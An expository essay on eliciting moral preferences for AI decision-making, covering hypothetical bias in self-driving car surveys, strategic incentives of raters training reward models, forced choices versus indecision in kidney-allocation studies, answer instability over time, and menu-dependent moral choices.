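The study shows that people answer differently as citizens and as customers, even when neither answer has consequences. Strictly speaking, this is not hypothetical bias, because both the approval and the refusal are survey answers and nobody bought a car. Real purchases might differ from what people said in the survey. People tend to overstate their interest in new products, but they may also worry less about rare accidents once they have used the cars for a few months.

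Even so, a designer who asked only the moral question could do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that a rule of sacrificing passengers would prevent another five. If the rule deterred one buyer in ten, it would save fewer than five people a year but lead to about 100 deaths that the cars would have prevented. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise argue that such a rule might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology.

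### Choosing the right comparison

For many AI decisions, researchers have no real choices to compare with survey answers. Nobody can arrange fatal accidents to see whether drivers do what they said in the Moral Machine. Haghani and colleagues argue that researchers can still assess hypothetical bias by using something more realistic than the survey, such as a driving simulator or a questionnaire straight after a ride in a self-driving car. If answers change as the setting becomes more realistic, that is a warning of bias, and the change may show its direction.

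But the most realistic setting is not always the relevant one. A driver with half a second to react may swerve out of panic, whereas engineers write a car's rules months in advance. The real decision most like theirs is a vote on a rule that voters know will apply. The Swiss referendums and the Quebec experiment show that researchers can study such votes. A city about to license self-driving taxis could put one rule to a panel of residents and promise to follow the result. Without putting anyone in danger, that would test whether consequences change people's answers.

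A different objection is that behaviour is the wrong standard. FeldmanHall's participants kept the money and let someone else receive a shock, but few people would conclude that a machine should do the same. The participants may have acted against their sincere values, and the survey may have recorded those values better than the experiment did. On this view, a hypothetical question is useful because it removes temptation.

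The objection is persuasive where temptation explains the gap, as it may in that experiment. It is weaker for the mouse experiment, where participants had nothing to gain from either choice. Hypothetical answers also do not always express considered values, since people may want to look good to the researcher or may not have thought about what they would have to give up. People who endorse self-sacrificing cars but oppose a law requiring them have not clearly endorsed anything, and a single abstract question would not have revealed this.

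How to treat hypothetical bias also depends on the system's purpose. If a hospital wants to predict how many patients will accept an AI system's advice, the bias is an error. If it wants to know which patients the system ought to put first, and people's survey answers differ from their actual choices, it has reason to find out why before using either.

### Raters who know that their answers train a model

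When people compare chatbot answers for a developer, their choices are hypothetical in the sense that they usually don't need the answer themselves, but consequential because the reward model will learn from them. The conditions for truthful answers help identify what could go wrong.

Many raters may not care about the outcome. If a company pays them for each comparison, their main incentive is to finish quickly, and they gain nothing by lying or by checking the facts. If the company also rewards them for agreeing with other raters, they do best by guessing what most of the others will say. A rater with an unusual but sincere view would then lose money by expressing it.

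Raters who do care have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs of answers to medical questions, and only one answer in each pair includes a warning. Nine raters prefer the answer with the warning in 30 per cent of pairs, and the tenth prefers it in 60 per cent. If all are honest, the answers with warnings win 33 per cent of comparisons. If the tenth rater always chooses the answer with the warning, that share rises to 37 per cent, which is closer to what the rater wants. A rater cannot exaggerate within a single comparison, because it offers only two answers, but can do so across many. Exaggerating is even easier if the developer also asks how much better one answer is.

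The questions are not independent, because each comparison changes a model that will score all future answers. A rater may reject a good answer to one question because they dislike the general habit it would encourage. Developers might want to know about that objection, but the reward model would be trained on it as a judgment that the answer was bad.

One person's exaggeration may not matter much in a dataset with a million comparisons. It would matter if many raters with the same view exaggerated, or if a small group supplied most of the data on a sensitive subject. Haghani and colleagues suggest telling respondents how large the sample is, to discourage them from manipulating the result. But in the Quebec experiment, the people whose answers differed from real choices were those who thought they had little influence, so telling raters that they hardly matter could make them less careful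 as well as less strategic.

Another possibility is to reward honesty directly with the Bayesian truth serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. People earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Prelec proved that, under his assumptions, telling the truth is a good strategy if others do the same, even for people who know they are in a minority. Menapace and Raffaelli compared a version of the method with real purchases in a grocery shop and found that it reduced hypothetical bias but did not eliminate it. Raters would need more time, because they would have to make a prediction as well as a choice in every comparison.

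Developers could also ask about rules separately from answers. A panel could vote on whether a chatbot should add warnings to medical advice, and the developer could promise to follow the result. If the panel's members care how the chatbot behaves, this comes close to the single yes-or-no vote for which truthful answers are the best strategy. It would work for a few important rules, but the developer would still need ordinary comparisons for everything the rules don't cover.

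## What do forced choices and changing answers hide?

Surveys like the Moral Machine make people pick one of two outcomes, usually in a single sitting. The answers cannot show whether a person would rather ignore the difference between the victims, cannot decide, or would answer differently next week. Researchers have added a third option or asked the same people the same question again to find out how common these cases are.

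### Treating victims equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because participants could not choose equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain what self-driving cars should do when someone must die, using one question for each of eight of the Moral Machine's nine factors. About half of the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7 per cent of those with two options chose to save women, but 97.9 per cent of those with the third option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment, when offered, was the most popular answer to every question except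 the one about saving more lives or fewer.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of *Nature* (*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*) that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. An option to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately would describe the same policy but sound much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a study of 843 Americans, they worded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and social status, but 53.1 per cent wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the gentler wording.

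Awad and colleagues also argue that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when judging the accidents. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. Bigman and Gray's figures for gender suggest people don't behave like this. They assigned people to the two versions at random, so both groups should have had similar views. If only 2.1 per cent of people reject equal treatment and 87.7 per cent save women when forced to choose, at least 85 per cent must want cars to ignore gender but still save women. Gender was the only difference on offer, so people who ignored it would have chosen at random. Ignoring a feature was easier in the Moral Machine, where respondents could base their choice on something else, such as who was crossing legally.

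The reply's best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after judging 13 accidents. Each slider ran from one preference to its opposite, such as saving the young to saving the old, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, where the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured saving high-status people in the accidents but set the slider to equal treatment. However, the website had set each slider's starting position from the person's earlier answers, which may have influenced where they left it. For at least one factor, about two-thirds of people did not move the slider, although the pattern was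 similar among those who did.

Part of the disagreement is about what equal treatment requires a car to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that ignoring personal features rules out some reasons for a decision but does not determine the decision. They gave 102 people a specific rule as the third option: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was chosen by 76 per cent, random choice by 67 per cent and alternation by 61 per cent. The table compares the share of people who chose the third option in the three studies.

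| Third option | Gender (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9 | 77.3 |
| Decide who dies without considering the feature | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5 | 41.2 |

The samples differed, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, the gender results are clear enough that designers should not read a forced choice as approval of a rule that favours women. Bigman and Gray make the same point with a thought experiment about race. A survey that forced people to choose between black and white victims might reveal a bias, but few respondents would want racist cars on the road. Many people do, however, want cars to favour the young even when the survey offers an alternative, and whether they are a majority depends on how the researcher describes that alternative.

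### What an opt-out measures

Econometricians often let respondents decline what is on offer, by buying neither product or keeping the present policy. Without this option, a survey can measure which of two train services people prefer but not how many would take a train. In a logit model the opt-out has its own constant, $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B} + e^{\alpha}}.$$

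If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, adding an opt-out doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B, so a survey that forces people to choose gives the same weights as one that doesn't.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this with 15 choices between kidney patients. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also flip a coin to decide who received the kidney. For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient.

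| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People chose the coin 30 per cent of the time. If they did so only when they saw no difference between the patients, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should predict the forced survey's result, and the majority patients would get 77 per cent of the votes. If IIA held, discarding the coin flips should predict it, and they would get 89 per cent. They actually got 83 per cent, and McElfresh and colleagues statistically rejected both assumptions. The evidence is somewhat weaker than their test implies, because the test pooled the votes even though each person cast 15.

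If the two groups had the same views, we can also estimate that undecided people without the coin option chose the majority patient about 71 per cent of the time. They leaned the same way as people who never wanted the coin, but less strongly. A model fitted to forced choices treats their reluctant choices like any others.

Choosing a coin flip also differs from a shopper's decision to buy nothing, because one of the patients still gets the kidney. Designers of moral surveys therefore have to state what will happen if a respondent opts out, or people may give the same answer while imagining different outcomes.

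### Reasons for not deciding

McElfresh and colleagues model each of several explanations of indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics. Consumer research supports some of them. For example, shoppers tend to buy nothing when no product is good enough, and they put off choosing when each product is better in some way.

| Why people might be undecided | Example |
|---|---|
| The options are about equally good | Two patients who differ only slightly in age |
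| Neither option is good enough | Two patients who would each gain little from a transplant |
| Both options are too good to reject | Two young parents who would each gain decades |
| Each option is better in some way | A younger patient and one with more children |

In every model, each possible response has a score, including "undecided", and the logit formula turns the scores into probabilities. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the values of the two patients and $\lambda$ for a threshold. If people are undecided when the difference is small, the scores are

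$$S_A = u_A - u_B, \qquad S_B = u_B - u_A, \qquad S_{\text{undecided}} = \lambda.$$

If respondents are undecided when neither patient seems a good enough candidate, the scores for patient A, patient B and "undecided" are $u_A$, $u_B$ and $\lambda$. This is a logit model with an opt-out constant.

The two models can make very different predictions. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and both patients have a value of 3. In the model based on small differences, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, and people are undecided 58 per cent of the time. In the model based on low value, the scores are 3, 3 and 1, and people are undecided 6 per cent of the time. If both patients had a value of 0, both models would predict 58 per cent. A survey about patients with low values could therefore fit both models equally well, and a hospital couldn't use it to predict how people would respond to two patients with high values.

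Designers should also be careful about using language models to fill in the indecision that forced choices leave out. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney dilemmas to several models released in 2024 and 2025. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when a coin flip was available. In 14 forced choices, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the answers from each model in the comparison. These figures aren't quite comparable, since the human figure comes from many people and each model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but they still did not match people's pattern of uncertainty.

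### Preferences about the whole rule

Some people's views concern the pattern of decisions, so no single case can express them. For example, someone may want the car to alternate between the two kinds of victim, so that what it should do now depends on what it did last time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) analyses such views by supposing that each person has several priorities, each of which ranks complete decision rules. Saving the most lives can be applied case by case, but priorities such as giving each group a fair share, helping whoever has received least, or treating similar people alike cannot.

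To answer a question about one case, a person has to judge which answer would make the whole rule better. For a priority that scores each rule $F$ with a value $u(F)$, the advantage of answer $y$ over answer $y'$ in case $x$ is

$$\Delta^F = u(F_{x \to y}) - u(F_{x \to y'}),$$

where $F_{x \to y}$ is the rule that gives $y$ in this case and follows $F$ everywhere else. If the priority is to save the most lives, the advantage is the same whatever happens elsewhere. If it is to give each group a fair share, the advantage can be positive or negative depending on the other cases, which the survey doesn't mention.

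For example, a clinic has one free appointment on Monday and one on Tuesday, and gives each to a patient from either the north or the south of a town. Anna scores each rule for assigning them by giving it one point for every appointment that goes north, because people there are slightly sicker. Ben scores rules the same way but adds ten points if each side gets one appointment.

| Monday | Tuesday | Anna's score | Ben's score |
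|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 2 | 2 |
| North | South | 1 | 11 |
| South | North | 1 | 11 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 |

A survey asks whether Monday's appointment should go north or south. For Anna, north is better by one point whatever happens on Tuesday. For Ben, north is worse by nine points if Tuesday's appointment also goes north, and better by eleven if it goes south. If he thinks these are equally likely, north is better by one point on average, as it is for Anna. The same holds for the question about Tuesday. With a scale of 1, the logit model predicts that each of them will answer "north" to each question 73 per cent of the time.

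Anna's and Ben's answers are statistically identical, so any method that learns only from these comparisons will infer the same rule for both. The usual method picks the rule that sends both appointments north, which is Anna's favourite but gives Ben only 2 of a possible 11 points. Flanigan and Si prove more generally that when a priority favours each answer equally strongly and equally often across the possible rules, adding it to a person's values changes at most how noisy their answers seem. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot reveal it.

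If the two sides do not balance exactly, the priority affects the answers, but the model can represent it wrongly. Suppose someone wants 52 per cent of appointments to go north and 48 per cent south. Asked about each appointment separately, they will lean slightly towards north. A system that always picks the option with the higher measured value will then send all the appointments north instead of 52 per cent.

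These results depend on how people imagine the cases they have not seen. Ben might assume that the clinic will keep favouring the south and answer "north" much more firmly. Or he might treat the survey as the rule and divide his answers between north and south, which an analyst would probably mistake for carelessness. No survey has yet shown how many people reason in each way.

A researcher could easily distinguish Anna from Ben by telling them that Monday's appointment went north and then asking where Tuesday's should go. Anna would still lean north, while Ben would almost always choose south. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to find out how much each one matters. Similarly, a rater who wants a chatbot to recommend a variety of charities across conversations cannot express this by comparing two answers to one request.

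### When priorities conflict

Priorities that can be applied case by case may still conflict. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway train will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and similar, the person is torn, as when it will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. The usual models keep only the difference between the totals, so they can't distinguish a torn person with totals of 0.45 and 0.40 from someone who hardly cares, with totals of 0.05 and 0.

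People who feel torn may not stand by an answer they were forced to give. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of the kidney interviews described earlier and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 participants. One person said they would not sleep well after deciding.

The paper tested how forced answers affect a model by simulating people choosing between candidates with five attributes. When the simulated people were undecided, they produced an answer in one of three ways. The table shows the resulting loss, as a percentage of the possible range in value, for typical decisions and for the worst case.

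| How undecided people answered | Average loss (%) | Worst-case loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5 | 21 |
| Used the most important attribute that favoured one option | 1.1 | 17 |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6 | 39 |

The models usually made good decisions but sometimes made very bad ones. A test on typical cases could easily miss this problem.

The simulations also compared ways of handling indecision. With moderate indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent when people could say they were undecided and the model used those answers, 1.8 per cent when the researchers discarded those answers, and 1.2 per cent when people had to choose. Forcing a choice led to this larger loss even though, in this version, the noise in the forced answers was exactly the kind the model assumed. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict made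 almost no difference. An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the two options are close or matter little, whereas a forced answer shows only which one the person probably prefers.

The advantage is likely to be smaller with real people. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that respondents might choose "undecided" to save effort, and that the gains may depend on letting the computer choose each question. Their simulated people also reported indifference without error, so those reports were unusually informative. When indecision was extremely common, the ideal forced answers did better. Every priority in the simulations could be applied case by case, so an "undecided" button would not solve Ben's problem.

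### The same question on another day

People also change their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the responses of the 52 who answered at least 300 questions.

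The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose their more frequent choice when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Average stability was at least 99 per cent for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent for three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life and the other only 10, but the second had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

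These figures overstate how consistent people are. Someone who chooses the same patient in nine sessions out of ten counts as 90 per cent stable, but their answers differ in 20 per cent of all pairs of sessions. Someone who decides by coin toss in all ten sessions will appear 62 per cent stable on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because for the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, in one case an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the instability either, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five attributes and answers to it were still 99 per cent stable.

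In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each patient had eight attributes, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when one patient was better on seven attributes and the other on one, and less stable when the advantages were evenly divided.

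The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Boerstler and colleagues had found that two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more chance error than the models of different people, which used all of their sessions. Even for an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

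Keswani and colleagues found that the 153 people with unstable answers and unstable models were harder to predict than the 147 people for whom both were stable. A neural network version of the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. In the unstable group, models trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate as time passed, with a clear trend for three of the four sessions used for training.

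### Noise, learning and changes of mind

Whether an AI system should follow the old answer or the new one depends on why the answer changed. The table shows three imaginary people who judge the same two patients in ten sessions.

| Explanation | Answers in order | What a designer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A B A A B A A A B A | Average all the answers |
| Learning what they think | B A B A B A A A A A | Give more weight to later answers |
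| A change of mind | B B B A A A A A A A | Use the new answer, after asking for the reason |

All three chose A seven times and are 70 per cent stable, so this measure is the same for all of them. The order of their answers helps only a little in telling them apart. If someone gives three B answers at random in ten sessions, the chance that all three fall in the first three sessions is 1 in 120. In a survey of several hundred people, noise alone could therefore produce a few who seem to have changed their minds.

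In Keswani and colleagues' study, people with stable answers relied more over the sessions on the attributes they considered most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better evidence of their values, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other attributes, which would make the earlier answers better evidence. The choices are compatible with both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

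A person's answers can also vary for other reasons. Someone who thinks two patients have an equal claim might deliberately choose a different one each time to be fair overall, as Ben might, even though their view of the rule is stable. Two weeks is also too short to learn much about real changes of mind, which might follow an illness in the family or a public debate.

### Why repeat agreement limits accuracy

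No model can reliably predict answers that people do not reliably repeat. Suppose that each time a person sees a certain pair of patients, they choose A with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, and that nothing observable predicts when they will choose B. The best prediction is always A, and it will be right a proportion $p$ of the time. If the person answers twice, the chance $r$ that the answers match is

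$$r = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}.$$

If 82 per cent of repeated answers match, the highest possible accuracy is 90 per cent. The limit is higher than the rate of agreement because a model can predict the person's usual answer, while the person's repeated answer sometimes differs from it. When $p$ varies between cases, applying the formula to the average rate of agreement slightly overstates the limit.

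On Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, even a model that always predicts each person's usual choice would be right only about 86 to 88 per cent of the time. A model with 85 per cent accuracy on such pairs therefore has little room for improvement. This may be one reason why the learned curves of Cousins and colleagues, which can represent thresholds and ignored attributes, predicted kidney choices hardly better than an ordinary logit model.

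The limit also depends on the mix of cases. If four-fifths of the cases in a survey are clear, with 99 per cent stability, and the rest are controversial, with 86 per cent, the best possible accuracy is 96 per cent. If an AI system is then used only on controversial cases, the limit falls to 86 per cent. Accuracy could drop by ten points with no change in people's values or the model's quality. To distinguish this drop from a real failure of transfer, researchers need to repeat some questions within each setting.

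The limit applies to predicting a person's next answer. It does not apply in the same way to predicting what share of a population will choose each option, because random changes in both directions partly cancel out. It also doesn't limit how well a system could follow the judgment someone would reach after careful thought. But a test against single survey answers cannot measure that, because it would count the system as wrong whenever it gave the considered judgment and the person had picked the other patient that day.

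## Are departures from the choice model mistakes or moral reasons?

When people's answers contradict a choice model, the modeller can correct the answers or change the model. Correcting the answers makes sense if respondents were careless or confused. But people can have good moral reasons for letting their choice between two options depend on what else is available, and a correction would then remove something that matters to them.

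### Why a moral choice may depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices from different menus (choice sets) are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when the basket holds two, but goes without fruit rather than take the last one.

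Suppose that 100 guests each have their own basket. Ninety follow this rule, and the other ten always take an apple. With one apple in each basket, only 10 guests take it. With two, all 100 take an apple, and about 50 of them take the original one. Adding a second apple has therefore raised the first one's share from 10 to about 50 per cent. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and regularity, the weaker condition that a new option never makes an existing one more popular. None of the guests is confused, but no random utility model with fixed values can reproduce their choices.

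A menu can also carry information. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner may reason that a kitchen able to cook frog's legs can also cook a good steak. Similarly, a doctor who sees palliative care on a list of treatments may infer that the patient is sicker than the notes suggest.

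The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that a third option can make a forbidden act permissible. *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* (Pummer, 2022) illustrates this with a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers. Someone could save them by turning the trolley onto a bystander, which would kill him, or by throwing the bystander at the trolley, which would paralyse him. According to Pummer, most people find all four judgments in the table plausible.

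| Ways to save the five | Turning the trolley | Hurling the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Turning only | Permissible | – |
| Hurling only | – | Impermissible |
| Turning or hurling | Impermissible | Permissible |

Turning the trolley harms the bystander as a side effect, while hurling him uses him as a means, which is harder to justify. But when both are possible, hurling him saves the same five people and leaves him alive. Someone who saves the five whenever they think it permissible will therefore do nothing if hurling the bystander is the only way to save them, but will hurl him if they could also have turned the trolley. Adding the option to turn the trolley violates both IIA and regularity, as adding the second apple did.

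Philosophers disagree about the explanation. On Graham's account, as Pummer presents it, hurling the bystander is acceptable because it replaces a greater harm to him that would itself have been justified. Pummer thinks it depends on what the bystander would accept. The bystander may refuse to be harmed at all, but add that he would rather be hurled if somebody is going to harm him anyway. Graham (2023) criticises this view in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, and *Against substitutive harm* argues that Kamm's principle is wrong. If Pummer is right, a survey would have to describe the bystander's wishes as well as his injuries.

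Kamm's principle also covers only acts that are in the interests of the person they harm. In Wiegmann and Meyer's second experiment, pushing a man in front of a train became more popular relative to doing nothing when people could also divert the train towards others. The principle can't justify this result, because the man gained nothing from the extra options.

*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses a case by the philosopher Joe Horton in which two children are in deadly danger. Somebody can save one or both of them, but only by losing both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong, because saving both requires no further sacrifice. Suppose that 30 people in 100 would give up their arms. If they can reach only one child, 30 save that child and 70 do nothing. If they can reach both, 30 save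 both, 70 do nothing and nobody saves only one. The odds of saving one child over doing nothing fall from 30:70 to zero when saving both becomes possible, so IIA fails.

Regularity holds in this case, and a mixed logit could fit the choices closely if it let people differ in how much they mind losing their arms. The judgments of right and wrong are harder to model. When both children are within reach, doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong, so a designer who turned these judgments into scores would score doing nothing above saving one. A machine that used the same scores when it could reach only one child would let that child die.

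Horton noticed a similar problem for people. The two judgments seem to imply that someone who is not going to save both children ought to save neither. He answers that anyone willing to save one child ought to save both or, failing that, save one. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* proposes instead that saving only one is wrong but becomes permissible if the person is not going to save both. Either way, a rule for machines would need to state what to do when the best option is unavailable, which cannot be done with a single score for each act.

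### Putting the menu into the options

The standard reply is that these examples describe the options badly, and that the contradictions disappear once each description includes the available alternatives. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and a polite guest can consistently prefer taking an apple when another remains to taking none, and taking none to taking the last one. Hurling a bystander whom one could otherwise permissibly kill is likewise a different act from simply hurling a bystander.

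Counting every option as a new option whenever the menu changes can make any set of choices consistent. But then choices from one menu cannot conflict with choices from another or help predict them. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more. A model with a separate value for each option in each menu would need 5,110 values instead of ten, and a survey covering a thousand of the menus would not help predict choices from the other thirteen.

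A modeller can avoid this by allowing only a few features of the menu to matter:

$$V_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + \gamma\, m_i(C).$$

Here $m_i(C)$ is 1 if option $i$ has a certain relation to the other options in the menu $C$, and 0 otherwise. For the fruit basket, it is 1 if taking the apple would leave none. For Horton's rescue, it is 1 if another option would save more children for the same sacrifice. The modeller can estimate $\gamma$ from some menus and use it to predict choices from others, because the same relation can occur in new menus.

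But the formula fits biases just as well as reasons. If $m_i(C)$ is 1 when the menu contains a clearly worse version of option $i$, then $\gamma$ measures the attraction effect. The estimate only measures how strongly a feature of the menu affects people's choices, so we can't use it to tell whether the feature ought to affect them. This is why Sen thinks we need to know something beyond the choices.

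More choice data will not show whether departures from the model are mistakes or moral reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on systems that try to learn people's biases and preferences together. Even if such a system favours simpler explanations, it can't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Someone who always picks the option with the highest value $V$ behaves exactly like someone who always picks the option with the lowest value of $-V$. To choose between these descriptions, the researcher has to assume something about what people want or what mistakes they make.

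### Signs of error and signs of consistency

Some effects are very hard to defend as moral reasons. In Wiegmann and Meyer's third experiment, people were much more likely to say that the man should be pushed if they had first judged a longer list of options. The order of a questionnaire can hardly change the man's claim not to be killed.

Other cases are less clear. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski describe Joshua Greene's argument that judgments about trolley problems are partly unreliable because they depend on personal force, meaning whether someone uses their own strength against the victim. Experiments can show that personal force affects people's judgments, but deciding whether it is morally irrelevant, as Greene believes, requires moral argument.

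There is also evidence that people's moral judgments can be very consistent when the menu changes. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. Participants could sacrifice no civilians, the maximum number or, in most scenarios, some number in between. The 21 scenarios varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many would be saved for each civilian killed. Each person judged the whole set twice, once when neither civilians nor soldiers had wanted the war and once when either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

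Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once. A model that gives a constant weight to each life would not predict this. If it values a civilian at less than the soldiers whom that death would save, it favours killing the maximum number of civilians, and otherwise it favours killing none. Guzmán and colleagues therefore fitted a curved function to the average answers. With its second parameter rounded to 2, it becomes

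$$v = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s},$$

where $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each further life on one side adds less, which favours a compromise. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to a scenario with six million soldiers at risk, in which each civilian killed saves two soldiers.

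| Version of the story | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared, of 3 million | Soldiers saved, of 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |

The researchers then used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether a fixed ranking of outcomes could explain each person's answers. A person violates GARP if some of their answers imply that one outcome is better than another and other answers imply the reverse, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. Among people who chose compromises in the version where neither group was willing, 59 per cent had no violations and 92 per cent had seven or fewer. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Simulated people who reacted to the numbers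 as participants did on average, but otherwise answered at random, had a median of 45.

Between the two versions, 78 per cent of participants changed some of their answers, mostly to put more of the harm on whoever was willing to bear it, as consent would justify. An analyst who pooled the versions without recording who had consented might have thought these participants were inconsistent.

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while slower reasoning favours saving the most lives. Greene and a colleague had suggested that the alarm's command is not negotiable, so Guzmán and colleagues inferred that, under the theory, people should never compromise. Greene objected that the theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". Cosmides,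 Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that this misses their main point, which is that no version of the theory explains why the compromises were so consistent with one another. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) still defends the idea of distinct emotional and rational responses, citing studies of people with brain damage, but accepts that the theory needs revision.

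The reply is fair about what Greene's theory leaves unexplained, but consistency is weaker evidence of moral weighing than the reply suggests, because a person can pass the test without thinking much about either group. Someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would pass, apart from small rounding errors. That choice always maximises the product of the two numbers, and anyone who maximises a fixed quantity of this kind satisfies GARP. Always choosing half can't explain all the answers, though, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

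The menus in this study also differed only in numbers of lives, so nothing comparable to taking the last apple gave people a reason to change their ranking. The results suggest that a modeller can often assume a stable ranking in such cases and treat small departures as slips, but they don't justify that assumption when the menu changes what an act means.

### Purifying preferences

To remove mistakes from people's choices, behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. They treat that choice as the person's real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this method preference purification.

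In one example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments contradict one another. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model that includes known biases, such as giving losses extra weight or misjudging probabilities. The doctor then sets the biases to zero and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. In the formula above, this would mean estimating $\gamma$ to explain the survey answers but leaving it out when a machine makes decisions. That seems right if $\gamma$ captures the effect of a decoy, but wrong if it captures a reluctance to take the last apple.

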